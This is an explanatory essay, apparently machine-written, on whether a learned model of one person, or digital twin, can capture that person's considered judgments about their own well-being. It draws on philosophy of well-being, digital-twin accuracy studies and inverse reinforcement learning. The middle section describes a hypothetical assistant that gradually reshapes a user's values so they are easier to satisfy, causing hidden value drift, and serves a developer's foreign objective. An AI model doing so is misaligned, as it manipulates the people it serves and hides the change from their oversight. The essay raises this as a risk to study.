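# Whether a Learned Model of a Person Could Reproduce That Person's Judgments About What Makes Their Life Go Well

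## The claim and the kinds of judgment it concerns

AI alignment is the field that works on getting artificial intelligence systems to act on the intentions or values of the people they serve. Much of the difficulty is in stating the goal. Designers tend to leave something out, and a capable system that pursues the incomplete goal can do harm in the area they forgot. One response is to have the system learn the goal from a person's purchases, messages, complaints and answers to questions. The result is a learned model of a person, which is a trained or prompted system that predicts how one particular person would answer, choose or judge.

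The claim is that a system guided by a sufficiently detailed model of one person's tastes might pursue what that person would, on consideration, call good for them, rather than some goal foreign to them. The claim has no single author. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes one version, the view that alignment with a single person means acting to satisfy that person's preferences. Other parts come from a textbook author, philosophers and posts on alignment forums. Together, they form a five-step argument.

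### The argument in five steps

1. A person's tastes and life judgments have a pattern.
2. With enough data about the person, a model can learn the pattern.
3. The learned pattern extends to new cases, and to the judgments the person would reach after reflection.
4. Engineers can make a system act on the learned pattern.
5. Acting on it leaves the person's values their own.

Taste here means what a person likes or picks in particular cases, before reflecting on it. A life judgment is a person's verdict on how well a life, their own or one described to them, goes for the person living it. Each later section tests one step of the argument. The conclusion needs all five steps to hold, so moderate confidence in each is not enough to support it. If each step had a 90 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 59 percent chance.

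The idea that there is a pattern to learn usually starts from a definition of preferences. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life they might lead, in such detail that watching amounts to living it. The viewer could then say which life they prefer, or that they are indifferent. Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines them technically as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if such preferences meet certain conditions, a single utility function *U* represents them, meaning that the person prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly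 when the expected value of *U* is higher under A. One condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Such a function would be the strictest form of the pattern in step 1.

Nobody can watch the films, so Russell ties the definition of preferences to behavior. A preference that made no difference to any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless, so choices are evidence of preferences. Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer and treat that prediction as one that may be wrong. He finds it straightforward to infer preferences from a choice between two pizzas, but more complicated when the choice is between future lives. Step 3 has to extend the inference from the simple case to the complicated one.

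The definition allows only preference or indifference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real preferences are often incomplete, because people hold values that they cannot weigh on one scale. To see how this differs from indifference, suppose someone cannot choose between a film of life as a nurse and a film of life as a musician. If they are truly indifferent, adding a slightly better kitchen to the nurse's life should make them prefer it. If they still cannot choose, the two lives are incomparable for that person, and no single utility function fits their preferences. The same critics argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they go. Russell had already conceded part of this by calling the notion of a stable preference an idealization. The strict form of step 1 therefore looks doubtful, but a looser form, in which the pattern has gaps and a good model reproduces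 them, survives the objection.

Ambitious value learning addresses steps 2 and 3 together. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behavior for an AI system to maximize. A system that only imitates how someone manages their money can at best do as well as they do, while one that has learned what they want the money for could do better. Shah presents this as a way to define the right behavior and sets aside whether anyone could compute it, so he assumes unlimited computing power and data. The data include what a person does in any simulated environment, even with false memories of their life so far.

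A reader objected that someone with a different past is a different person with different values, so these observations would never produce one consistent function. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories up to the present and varying only what comes afterward, which partly repairs the definition. Shah also accepted that a person's goals, even on reflection, may depend on which convincing moral arguments they happen to hear. If so, step 3 may have several correct answers for the same person.

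A less formal idea does not use a utility function. Contributors to alignment forums hypothesize that, because any learning task can be framed as a prediction task, a powerful enough model that learns only to predict recorded behavior will acquire a full model of the preferences behind it. They also raise doubts, since the recorded behavior may be too noisy or the approach may require too much data.

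Step 4 draws support from Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), which suggests that people care about others by mentally simulating them, predicting what they would want, and finding it rewarding when the simulated person gets it. Sotala has no particular interest in ball-jointed dolls, but enjoys the thought of a friend who collects them getting a new one, and would want to know if the friend lost interest. People need to simulate others anyway, since even carrying a table with someone requires guessing what they will do. Kindness then requires only one more component, which is to intrinsically value the other person getting what they want. An AI system that follows instructions well must already simulate people to some degree, so ordinary progress in capability might supply most of what alignment needs.

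The weak point is the extra component, care for the person being simulated, because an accurate simulation can exist without it. Sotala also describes a servant who must predict a despot's wishes to avoid punishment and who may hate the despot. One reader replied that kindness may seem simple only because we are unaware of the circuitry behind it. Sotala adds that people seem to model each other partly by using their own minds as the template, while language models have a very different architecture, and that a system tied to one person's preferences might be indifferent to everyone else's.

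The first four steps do not guarantee the fifth. Human preferences change with experience, and Russell warns that a machine could gradually mold them to make them easier to satisfy. Because preferences change, it is also unclear whether the machine should serve the person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average over time.

### Four things a model could match

Ruth is an invented 54-year-old district nurse who plays the viola in an amateur quartet on Thursdays. A model of Ruth could aim to reproduce what she picks, what she says she likes, how she rates a whole life, or what she would judge after reflection.

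Ruth's choices are the easiest to record. Most evenings she watches short home-renovation clips on her phone for an hour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists came to rely on this kind of evidence because choices can be observed, while pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure. Recommender systems, the software that selects items for a feed or a shop page, often rely on choices too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that many papers in that field assume users find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with.

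When asked what she likes, Ruth sincerely names long documentaries and Schubert, and she does enjoy both when she gets to them. Her answer and the way she spends her evenings are both evidence of her taste, but they support different recommendations. Chatbot developers collect something close to the first kind of evidence, what people say they like, when they train on users' ratings of responses. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for well-being, describes the resulting standard of success as whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. It proposes also measuring delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress toward goals. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean the narrow focus on immediate preferences, and examines possible long-term harms to thinking ability, relationships, emotional life, and agency and identity.

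The third target is the life judgment. Surveys usually ask "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" and take an answer from 0 to 10. Ruth says 7. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2020), the philosopher Michael Plant notes that people answer this question in thirty seconds or less, whereas a detailed account of how happy someone was over a single day takes about forty minutes. Life ratings are attractive for training and testing a model because they are so quick to collect. But the philosopher Dan Haybron, whose objection Plant discusses, doubts that most people have a settled way of adding up the good and bad things in their lives, and concludes that any overall rating is substantially arbitrary. Plant answers that if people are the authorities on their own lives, they may add things up however they please. This works as a defense of the person's authority, but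 it does not help someone trying to predict the rating, because to the extent that Ruth's 7 is arbitrary, there is no pattern to learn.

Life judgments also cover lives that Ruth has not lived. Her employer has offered her a management post with more money and no free Thursdays. If someone described the two futures to her over lunch, she would say the manager's life is better. If she then spent a month on the question, went through the household accounts, and talked to two former colleagues who took such posts, she would judge that the life with her patients and the quartet is better. This later judgment is her considered judgment. A person's considered judgment is the one they would give after information, time and reflection of a kind they accept. Ruth's considered good is what is good for her according to her considered judgments.

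Dale Dorsey, a philosopher of well-being, has proposed a more exact version of the fourth target, which Anthony Kelley describes and then attacks in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* (2021). On Dorsey's view, a thing is good for a person if and only if the person would believe it good for them, once their beliefs about their own good were coherent and they had fully considered all the relevant ways the thing might be. Someone may believe that being a philosopher is good for them but that none of a philosopher's activities are, and to be coherent they would have to give up one of these beliefs. Someone else may want to be a philosopher because they expect fame and fortune, and full consideration would correct that expectation. Other writers appeal instead to the judgment of an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of the person.

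People's considered judgments can also reverse their earlier ones. Plant describes a Reformed Hedonist who was very satisfied with life as a hard-partying student but decides in old age that life was going badly then. A model fitted to the student's ratings would rate those years differently from one fitted to the old person's, though each would be accurate about the judgments it was fitted to.

The argument depends on the fourth target, but most of the evidence that is easy to gather concerns the first two. A model that correctly predicts Ruth's next renovation clip 95% of the time may be useless for questions about the management post.

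### Whether matching a person's judgments is enough

Even if a model matched Ruth's considered judgments perfectly, we could still ask whether the things she judges good for her really are. The answer depends on which theory of well-being is correct. In philosophy, "well-being" means what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else. Since Derek Parfit's work in 1984, philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Life-satisfaction theories are a later candidate for a fourth.

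Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure counts whatever the person thinks of it, so for a hedonist Ruth's judgments are only evidence of her feelings. In Plant's Struggling Artist case, the artist is poor, rejected and miserable and could be happier as an accountant, but emphatically judges the artist's life to be better. On the hedonist view, a system that matched this judgment would keep the artist in the worse life. Judgment and pleasure also diverge in survey data. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) cites findings that high income has a larger effect on life satisfaction than on momentary happiness, so the management post might raise Ruth's rating of her life more than her mood.

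The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life without their knowing the experiences were simulated. Most people do not want to plug in, and they say this is because they want to do things, not merely seem to do them. Hedonists can reply that people who value activities for their own sake get more pleasure from them, so hedonism would predict the aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled.

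On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Versions of the theory differ over which desires count, and many were developed in response to problem cases. If only present desires count, an adolescent who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother is better off doing so. If all desires over a lifetime count equally, it is good to take a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning, because each craving is then satisfied. Parfit proposed counting only global desires, those about one's life as a whole or a large part of it, which avoids this result for most people because few want a life of addiction. But an orphan who grew up in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he does not know what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. This case favors counting informed desires, the ones a person would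 have with all the facts. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed, wants above all to count blades of grass raises the question of whether satisfying even informed desires is enough to make a life go well.

Each of these versions gives a learned model a different target. Matching Ruth's choices comes closest to serving her present desires, matching her life judgments comes closest to serving her global desires, and matching her considered judgments comes closest to serving her informed desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a restriction that bears directly on step 4, which is that on a desire theory the person must actually have the desire. If Ruth would want a quieter life once she had the facts, but does not want one now, giving it to her now satisfies no desire of hers. A system that did so because it correctly predicted what she would want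 would not have benefited her.

A life-satisfaction theorist holds that a person's well-being consists in their own judgment of how their life is going. On this theory, matching the person's judgment comes closest to being enough, because that judgment determines how well their life is going. Plant argues that this theory is the same as the global desire theory, and that it is the only view on which people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. He rejects it because, if judging that my life is going maximally well makes it so, I can reach the maximum by deciding to judge it that way for any reason, even that two is a prime number. Plant calls this automaximisation. The philosopher L. W. Sumner, who defends a life-satisfaction theory, requires the judgment to be informed and free of manipulation. Plant replies that a well-informed, autonomous person can still choose to automaximise.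 Sumner's requirement still matters for an AI system, because persuading Ruth to call her life a 10 may be much easier than improving it.

Kelley raises a different objection to theories that rest on the person's judgment. Felicity, a philosophy professor, becomes convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children, a successful career and many friends. Mallory, who holds the same belief, spends her remaining years under torture. Even with coherent beliefs and full consideration, neither would judge that anything is good or bad for her, so such a theory cannot rank Felicity's later life above Mallory's. A perfect model of either woman's judgments would also identify nothing as good or bad for her. Few people hold Felicity's view, but the case shows that a model can reproduce a person's considered judgments and still fail to identify a benefit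 that almost everyone else can see.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, make a person's life go better whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, a model that matched Ruth's judgments could still be wrong about what is good for her, because Ruth herself could be wrong however long she reflected. Some philosophers soften this with a hybrid view, on which these things benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them. The usual reason for this condition, given by Peter Railton, is that a person's good should engage them at least somewhat.

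The disagreement matters less in practice because the theories often agree about which lives go well. The Happier Lives Institute observes that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on all of them. A model of Ruth's considered judgments could therefore be a useful proxy for her well-being even if those judgments do not settle what is good for her. Another reason to follow her judgments does not depend on any theory of well-being. Plant mentions the view that justice requires respecting people's own beliefs about what makes their lives go best, even where overriding those beliefs would benefit them. Both points support pursuing the considered good, which is the subject of the five-step argument, but neither shows that it is the same as well-being.

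There is less reason to model cruder targets, such as a person's preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists the divergence between preferences and well-being among the problems that further refining present safety training cannot fix.

### Measuring a match, and what a match can hide

Ruth is not perfectly consistent, which limits how well any model can match her answers. Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. If Ruth answers 100 questions in March and repeats 80 of her answers in April, her agreement is 80 percent. A model that matches 72 of the March answers should be compared with those 80 rather than with all 100, so it has reached 90 percent of Ruth's agreement with herself. The model should also be compared with guessing the majority answer, the one most people give, to every question. If that already matches Ruth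 on 65 questions, the model's knowledge of Ruth in particular has added 7 matches.

Once a system acts, it is usually scored on preference satisfaction, the degree to which it satisfies the preferences a person holds at that time. If Ruth wants her Thursdays free, an AI assistant keeps them free for 50 weeks of the year, and she reports that she is pleased, the assistant has done well on that preference.

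The assistant may also have a foreign objective, meaning a goal that does not come from the person it serves. Such a goal could be to match the majority's taste, increase time spent on a product, or serve the developer's aims. If the assistant fills Ruth's free evenings with a particular streaming service because its developer earns a fee for each hour watched, earning that fee is a foreign objective, even when she enjoys the program.

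Hidden value drift, which is harder to detect, is a change in a person's values that a system causes, that the person would not have endorsed beforehand, and that satisfaction scores do not show. Suppose rehearsals are difficult to schedule and evenings at home are easy. Over two years the assistant mentions the cold, the traffic and the new series, and Ruth gradually stops caring about the quartet. She now wants to stay in on Thursdays and does, and her satisfaction is as high as before. She would have objected if anyone had described this outcome to her at the start. If a friend had talked her into trying opera and she had come to love it, her values would also have changed, but in a way she would have welcomed.

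At any single moment, a system that gives Ruth what she wants gets the same score as one that changes what she wants until she is satisfied. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that an account of alignment based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect a person's agency from systems that gain compliance by shaping what the person wants. Detecting the difference requires a record from before the person's preferences changed. One possible record is a frozen model, a copy of the model of Ruth kept unchanged from a given date so that its predictions can be compared with what she says two years later.

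## Gathering evidence about one person

A frozen model of Ruth can record what she valued only if it matched her well when it was frozen. Researchers often call a model of one specific person a digital twin. Most of the recent ones start from a large language model, a system trained on a huge amount of text to predict how text continues. Without evidence about Ruth, such a model can only produce answers that people in general are likely to give. Its builders have to decide what to find out about her and how to give the model that information.

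### Kinds of evidence and ways of using it

Demographic facts are the easiest evidence to collect. A developer could tell the model that Ruth is a woman of 54 with moderate politics and ask it to answer as she would, but every woman fitting that description would get much the same prediction. A short paragraph in Ruth's own words could add that she is a nurse and plays the viola. A survey could add several hundred answers in a fixed format, which makes people easy to compare but limits Ruth to the topics it covers. In a long interview, she can bring up what matters to her and explain why. Messages, posts and the yearly rounds of a panel survey already exist and may cover decades, though nobody collected them to find out what makes her life go well.

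The simplest way to use this material is to put it in the prompt, the text given to a model before it answers, and ask how this person would respond to a new question. Fine-tuning instead changes the model by continuing its training on examples, which can come from other people. The model then learns how an interview relates to survey answers across hundreds of participants, and applies that to someone new. This requires other people's answers to the question of interest, which are easy to collect for a question about the courts but much harder to collect for whether Ruth should take the management post.

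### A comparison on 1,052 people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared most of these inputs on the same 1,052 US adults. The study's November 2026 version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate the participants, who answered in the summer of 2024. Three members of the team have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

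Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. It followed a script that other researchers had written for a national interview project and added about 80 follow-up questions per person. Topics included childhood, work, money and politics, and the last two questions were about what people hoped for and what they valued most. Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. They also wrote a short paragraph about themselves. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the questionnaire and the games.

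In the main test, the simulation had to pick the exact option the person had chosen on each of 150 General Social Survey (GSS) questions. Park and colleagues withheld the person's answer to the question being predicted and dropped 27 questions that nearly repeated something from the interview. When the input was a survey, the model received the person's other GSS answers and their answers to a personality questionnaire.

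| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches | Matches divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap between majority answer and retest closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 44% | – |
| Majority answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
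| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The prompted model with both interview and survey scores 72.8% in exact matches, which is 92% of the retest agreement of 79.5%. An earlier version of the study, with the older model GPT-4o, reported 85% on the same scale. The 92% overstates how much the model captured about the person, because the majority answer alone scores 75% on that scale. In exact matches, retest agreement is 20.2 points above the majority answer. The prompted model gains 13.5 of those points, or 67%, and the fine-tuned model gains 15.9, or 79%.

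Retest agreement is a benchmark, not a hard ceiling, because people's second answers contain noise too. Timing also helps the simulation somewhat, since it predicts survey answers partly from other answers the person gave at about the same time. When predictions from the interview and survey together were compared with answers given two weeks later, agreement fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. Agreement fell more for the survey alone (1.6 points) than for the interview alone (0.9), so the survey may partly capture how the person felt that day, which matters for predicting Ruth's lasting judgments.

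Predictions based on demographics or the self-written paragraph were barely more accurate than guessing the majority answer. The paragraph may have helped so little because people wrote about things that had little bearing on the questions. One participant wrote about loving nature, new restaurants and time with family, which is little help in predicting their view of the courts. The interview transcripts contained more relevant information. In 200 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 found explicit answers to about 10% of the GSS questions and a reasonable basis for inferring the answers to another 31%. A participant who mentions 17 years on disability, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Even on the remaining questions, the interview simulation scored about 5 points higher than the demographic one, and Park and colleagues do not fully know why.

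A much shorter interview keeps most of this benefit. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, equivalent to 96 of the 120 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth kept about three quarters of the interview's lead over demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than one point. This is encouraging for anyone who has to collect the evidence, but it could mean either that a person's answers follow from fairly few facts about them or that the model cannot use the finer detail. It is hard to tell which is true from broad survey questions. For example, the importance of Thursdays to Ruth might not affect any of her GSS answers but still determine what she thinks of the management post.

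The gain from fine-tuning also depended on having information about the individual. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model whose weights are public, on some participants' answers and tested it on other participants. With interviews and surveys as input, training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. A version trained with demographics alone reached only 62.2%. When other people's answers are available, a conventional statistical classifier can work instead of a language model. One reached 72.6% from survey answers and demographics, after training on about 840 other people's answers to each question. The prompted Claude model matched that result without being given anyone else's answers, so its result is more relevant to questions specific to Ruth's life.

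### Personality and choices with money at stake

Richer evidence also improved predictions of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five scores with the simulated ones. The average correlation was 0.73 when the simulation used demographics, 0.83 when it used the interview and 0.86 when it used both the interview and survey, compared with 0.95 when the person retook the test. Removing 80% of the interview lowered the interview-only correlation to 0.80.

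These numbers overstate how well the simulations capture individual people. The correlation is calculated across the five traits within one person, so a model can score well by predicting which traits most people rate highly in themselves. The demographic simulation reached 0.73 although its trait scores were, on average, no closer to the truth than the sample mean. To test a model of Ruth, we would rather check whether it ranks her correctly against other people on each trait. On that measure, the interview simulation's correlation was 0.56, and the retest figure was 0.86.

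In the economic games, rich evidence did not improve predictions. In one game, a participant divided $5 with a stranger. In another, they could send up to $3 to a stranger, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. Park and colleagues measured the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 for simulations given demographics and 0.29 for those given the interview and survey, while predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The participants' own retest error was 0.21. People therefore behaved fairly consistently, but the simulations missed most of what distinguished them from one another. Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices across people averaged 0.11 for the interview simulation, compared with 0.44 for the retest.

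One likely reason is that the interviews contained little relevant evidence. Claude found a basis for inferring how someone would play in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations seem to have relied on the model's default behavior instead. In the game with the tripled transfer, the model sent 50% of its money when it had no information about anyone and 52% when it had the interview and survey, while the participants sent 68%. The fine-tuned model achieved an error of 0.24, lower than any prompted simulation, by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A developer who looked only at the error score would therefore have picked the model that distinguished least between people.

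These five games were the only part of the test in which an answer cost the participant money. A system that acts for Ruth would constantly face choices that require her to give something up, so the failure matters more than the small number of games might suggest.

### Generic answers

When a model lacks enough evidence about a person, it still produces an answer, and that answer reflects its training. If an assistant acts on such an answer for Ruth, it pursues an objective that isn't hers, though no one intended this. Its developer would believe it was pursuing her taste when it was pursuing something closer to the typical person's.

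Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, proposed a way to detect this. They ran the same model with no information about anyone, then checked whether the simulation of a person agreed more with this generic run or with the person. Park and colleagues repeated the test on 200 of their participants. The demographic simulation matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. The simulation based on the interview and survey matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

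The questions on which a simulation departs from the generic answer are the most revealing. Out of 100 questions, the demographic simulation departed from the generic answer on 25 and matched the person on about 12 of those. The richer simulation departed on 36 and matched on about 24. Each simulation also matched the person on roughly 49 questions where it gave the generic answer. Nearly all of the richer simulation's advantage therefore came from departing more often and being right more often when it did.

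Some stereotyping remained. Real participants' attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their political ideology. The correlation was 0.57 in the demographic simulation and still 0.38 in the one that used interviews and surveys. These simulations would make someone whose opinions do not follow a party line seem more partisan than they are.

### Weaker results from other studies

Peng and colleagues did not find the reversal in favor of the person in their original study, although their twins also had rich data. They built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. They then asked the same people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

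Each twin's closeness score was one minus the average distance between its answers and the person's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, closeness is 0.833. Because near misses earn partial credit, even random answers scored 0.629. The model with no personal information scored 0.734, twins built from demographics scored 0.746, and twins built from the full data scored 0.748. The last two scores were statistically indistinguishable. The full-data twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented, and on 154 of the 164 outcomes they varied less than the real answers did.

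The full data did help the twins rank people. Across participants, the correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins built from demographics and 0.08 for twins given no personal information. Peng and colleagues give an example of how ranking can improve without the answers getting closer. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, and fuller twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the fuller twins have the order right. This helps a researcher comparing groups, but it is less useful to Ruth, because her assistant needs her actual answer rather than her rank.

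Differences between the models may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1. Changing the settings and trying newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised their average correlation to 0.23 at best. In the study by Park and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 added about 4 points of GSS accuracy. These gains seem too small to explain the whole gap.

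The evidence's relevance to the question is probably more important. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from an interview on similar subjects and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Predictions were also generic for the economic games, where the interviews held little relevant evidence. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the input directly when predicting answers to personality questionnaires. Selected facts relevant to personality worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, while demographics worked much less well.

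A small amount of closely related evidence can make predictions about a person noticeably more accurate. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) studied 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Language models received a profile of each smoker and seven of their ratings, then predicted the other three. The best versions chose the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the smoker was rating. Methods that didn't use the person's own past ratings never exceeded 39%.

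Social media posts seem to be much weaker evidence. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models a person's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. Including the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. Predictions were worst for people with very high or very low scores, who are the people a generic answer fits least. The models were old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones might do better with the same posts. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model could learn Ruth's values from whatever text she happens to have left behind.

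More structured records give better predictions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years and has more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They added the questions with the most varied answers first, reasoning that a question everyone answers alike reveals little about an individual. Predictions kept improving as they added questions, but the gains shrank after the first three quarters. Past answers in their original form produced closer predictions than a written summary. The best closeness score was 0.788, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the average that Peng and colleagues found. The test questions came from the same panel as the evidence, which again suggests that these methods work best close to what the person has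 already said.

A model can score well on average and still capture little of how individuals differ. Zhang and Ma tested six models on 17 decision tasks, using the same participant data as Peng and colleagues. Overall accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations across people on single questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. The simulated people also made more textbook-rational choices than real people do. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but with five of the models, only 0.2% to 9.4% of the simulated people refused it. An assistant built this way would tend to replace a person's reluctance with a textbook-rational choice.

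Twins' answers can also make a person look more respectable than the person's own answers would. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins reported using platforms such as Netflix and TikTok less than the participants did, and they were less accurate on questions where one answer looked better socially. A twin of Ruth might mention the documentaries and Schubert but leave out the renovation clips.

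### Attitudes and well-being

Most of these results have little to do with what makes a person's life go well. Han and colleagues predicted taste in messages, and Di Cursi and colleagues predicted personality. Peng and colleagues covered a wide range of attitudes and decisions, from privacy to luxury goods. Of the 150 GSS questions in Park and colleagues' study, 97 concern voting or political, social and moral attitudes, and 35 concern facts and behavior. The other 18 are self-descriptions, which include health and happiness but also social class and religious identity.

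On the self-descriptions, predictions from demographics matched 45% of answers, those from the survey 62%, those from the interview 66%, and those from the survey and interview combined 68%. The retest matched 76%. The interview was more useful than the survey here, but less useful for attitudes. This makes sense because people talk about their health and mood when they tell the story of their life. In their interviews, they stated or implied the answers to 72% of the self-description questions but only about a quarter of the attitude questions. Letting Ruth talk may therefore be a better way to learn about her well-being than giving her another questionnaire.

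The GSS also includes a question about general happiness, which comes close to a life judgment. The demographic simulation gave the same answer for all 1,052 people. In the study's earlier analysis with GPT-4o, simulated and real answers to this question had a correlation of 0.54 across people. The correlation was 0.43 for satisfaction with work and 0.67 for satisfaction with money, and the interview script includes a direct question about how people feel about their finances. A model with the right evidence can thus predict moderately well who is content. But these questions cover only the life someone already has, not a possible one like the life Ruth would have in the management post.

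## Separating what a person values from their mistakes

Even a model that predicted every choice Ruth makes could be wrong about what she values. People act partly on their values and partly on impulse, habit and false beliefs, and a record of choices shows only the combined result. An assistant needs to distinguish Ruth's values from these other influences to do better for her than she does for herself.

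Suppose Ruth takes cake over salad at supper on 7 nights in 10. Her odds of taking cake are 7 to 3, so the log-odds are ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Many statistical models of choice treat the log-odds as the difference in value between the two options plus any other push toward one of them. At least three descriptions of Ruth fit this number.

| Description of Ruth | Value of cake minus value of salad | Other push toward cake | Sum | Cake nights predicted | Cake nights without the push |
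|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers cake | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| Prefers salad but acts on impulse | −0.50 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 70% | 38% |
| Loves cake but feels guilty | 2.00 | −1.15 | 0.85 | 70% | 88% |

A helpful assistant keeps cake in the house if Ruth simply prefers it, but leaves it off the shopping list if she chooses it on impulse. Observing ten more years of suppers would make the 0.85 more precise, but would not show how much of it reflects preference and how much reflects impulse.

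### Why more data and simpler explanations may not help

Inferring what someone values from how they behave is called inverse reinforcement learning. It usually produces a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that behavior alone cannot determine this function if we don't know how rational the person is.

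Armstrong and Mindermann's proof splits a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) equals the observed behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can output that behavior whatever the reward function is. Watching the person therefore rules out no reward function. If an assistant picks one that fits and maximizes it, they show that we cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

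Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose a simple one. This preference for simplicity is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

- Ruth values nothing, and her planner just lists what she does.
- Ruth values doing exactly what she does, and she does it perfectly.
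- Ruth hates everything she does, and she always picks what she hates most.

Anyone with a program that reproduces Ruth's behavior can build each of these absurd pairs of planner and reward function by adding a few lines. No pair that fits her behavior can be much shorter than that program, since applying the planner to the reward function also reproduces the behavior. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.

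A sensible pair probably also has to specify which of Ruth's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, a bias called anchoring. A sensible pair would have to specify why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is a conjecture.

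Critics on alignment forums have objected that the same reasoning would discredit physics. A "law" that merely lists every event in history also fits all the data, but few people think that makes simplicity useless for finding laws. The critics add that a sensible pair could be complex and still be the shortest description of Ruth's behavior, if values and errors really produce it. This weakens the case that the absurd pairs are simpler, but it is less effective against another result in the same paper. Reversing the sign of every value in a sensible pair, and reversing the planner too, leaves the behavior the same and hardly changes the length. Such a double negation would not affect any prediction in physics, but it would determine whether Ruth's assistant helped her or worked against her.

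Assuming that people usually get more of what they value than of what they hate would exclude the reversed pair, in which a person's values are the opposite of what they seem and the person acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about when a friend is being irrational. The result rules out learning values from behavior alone.

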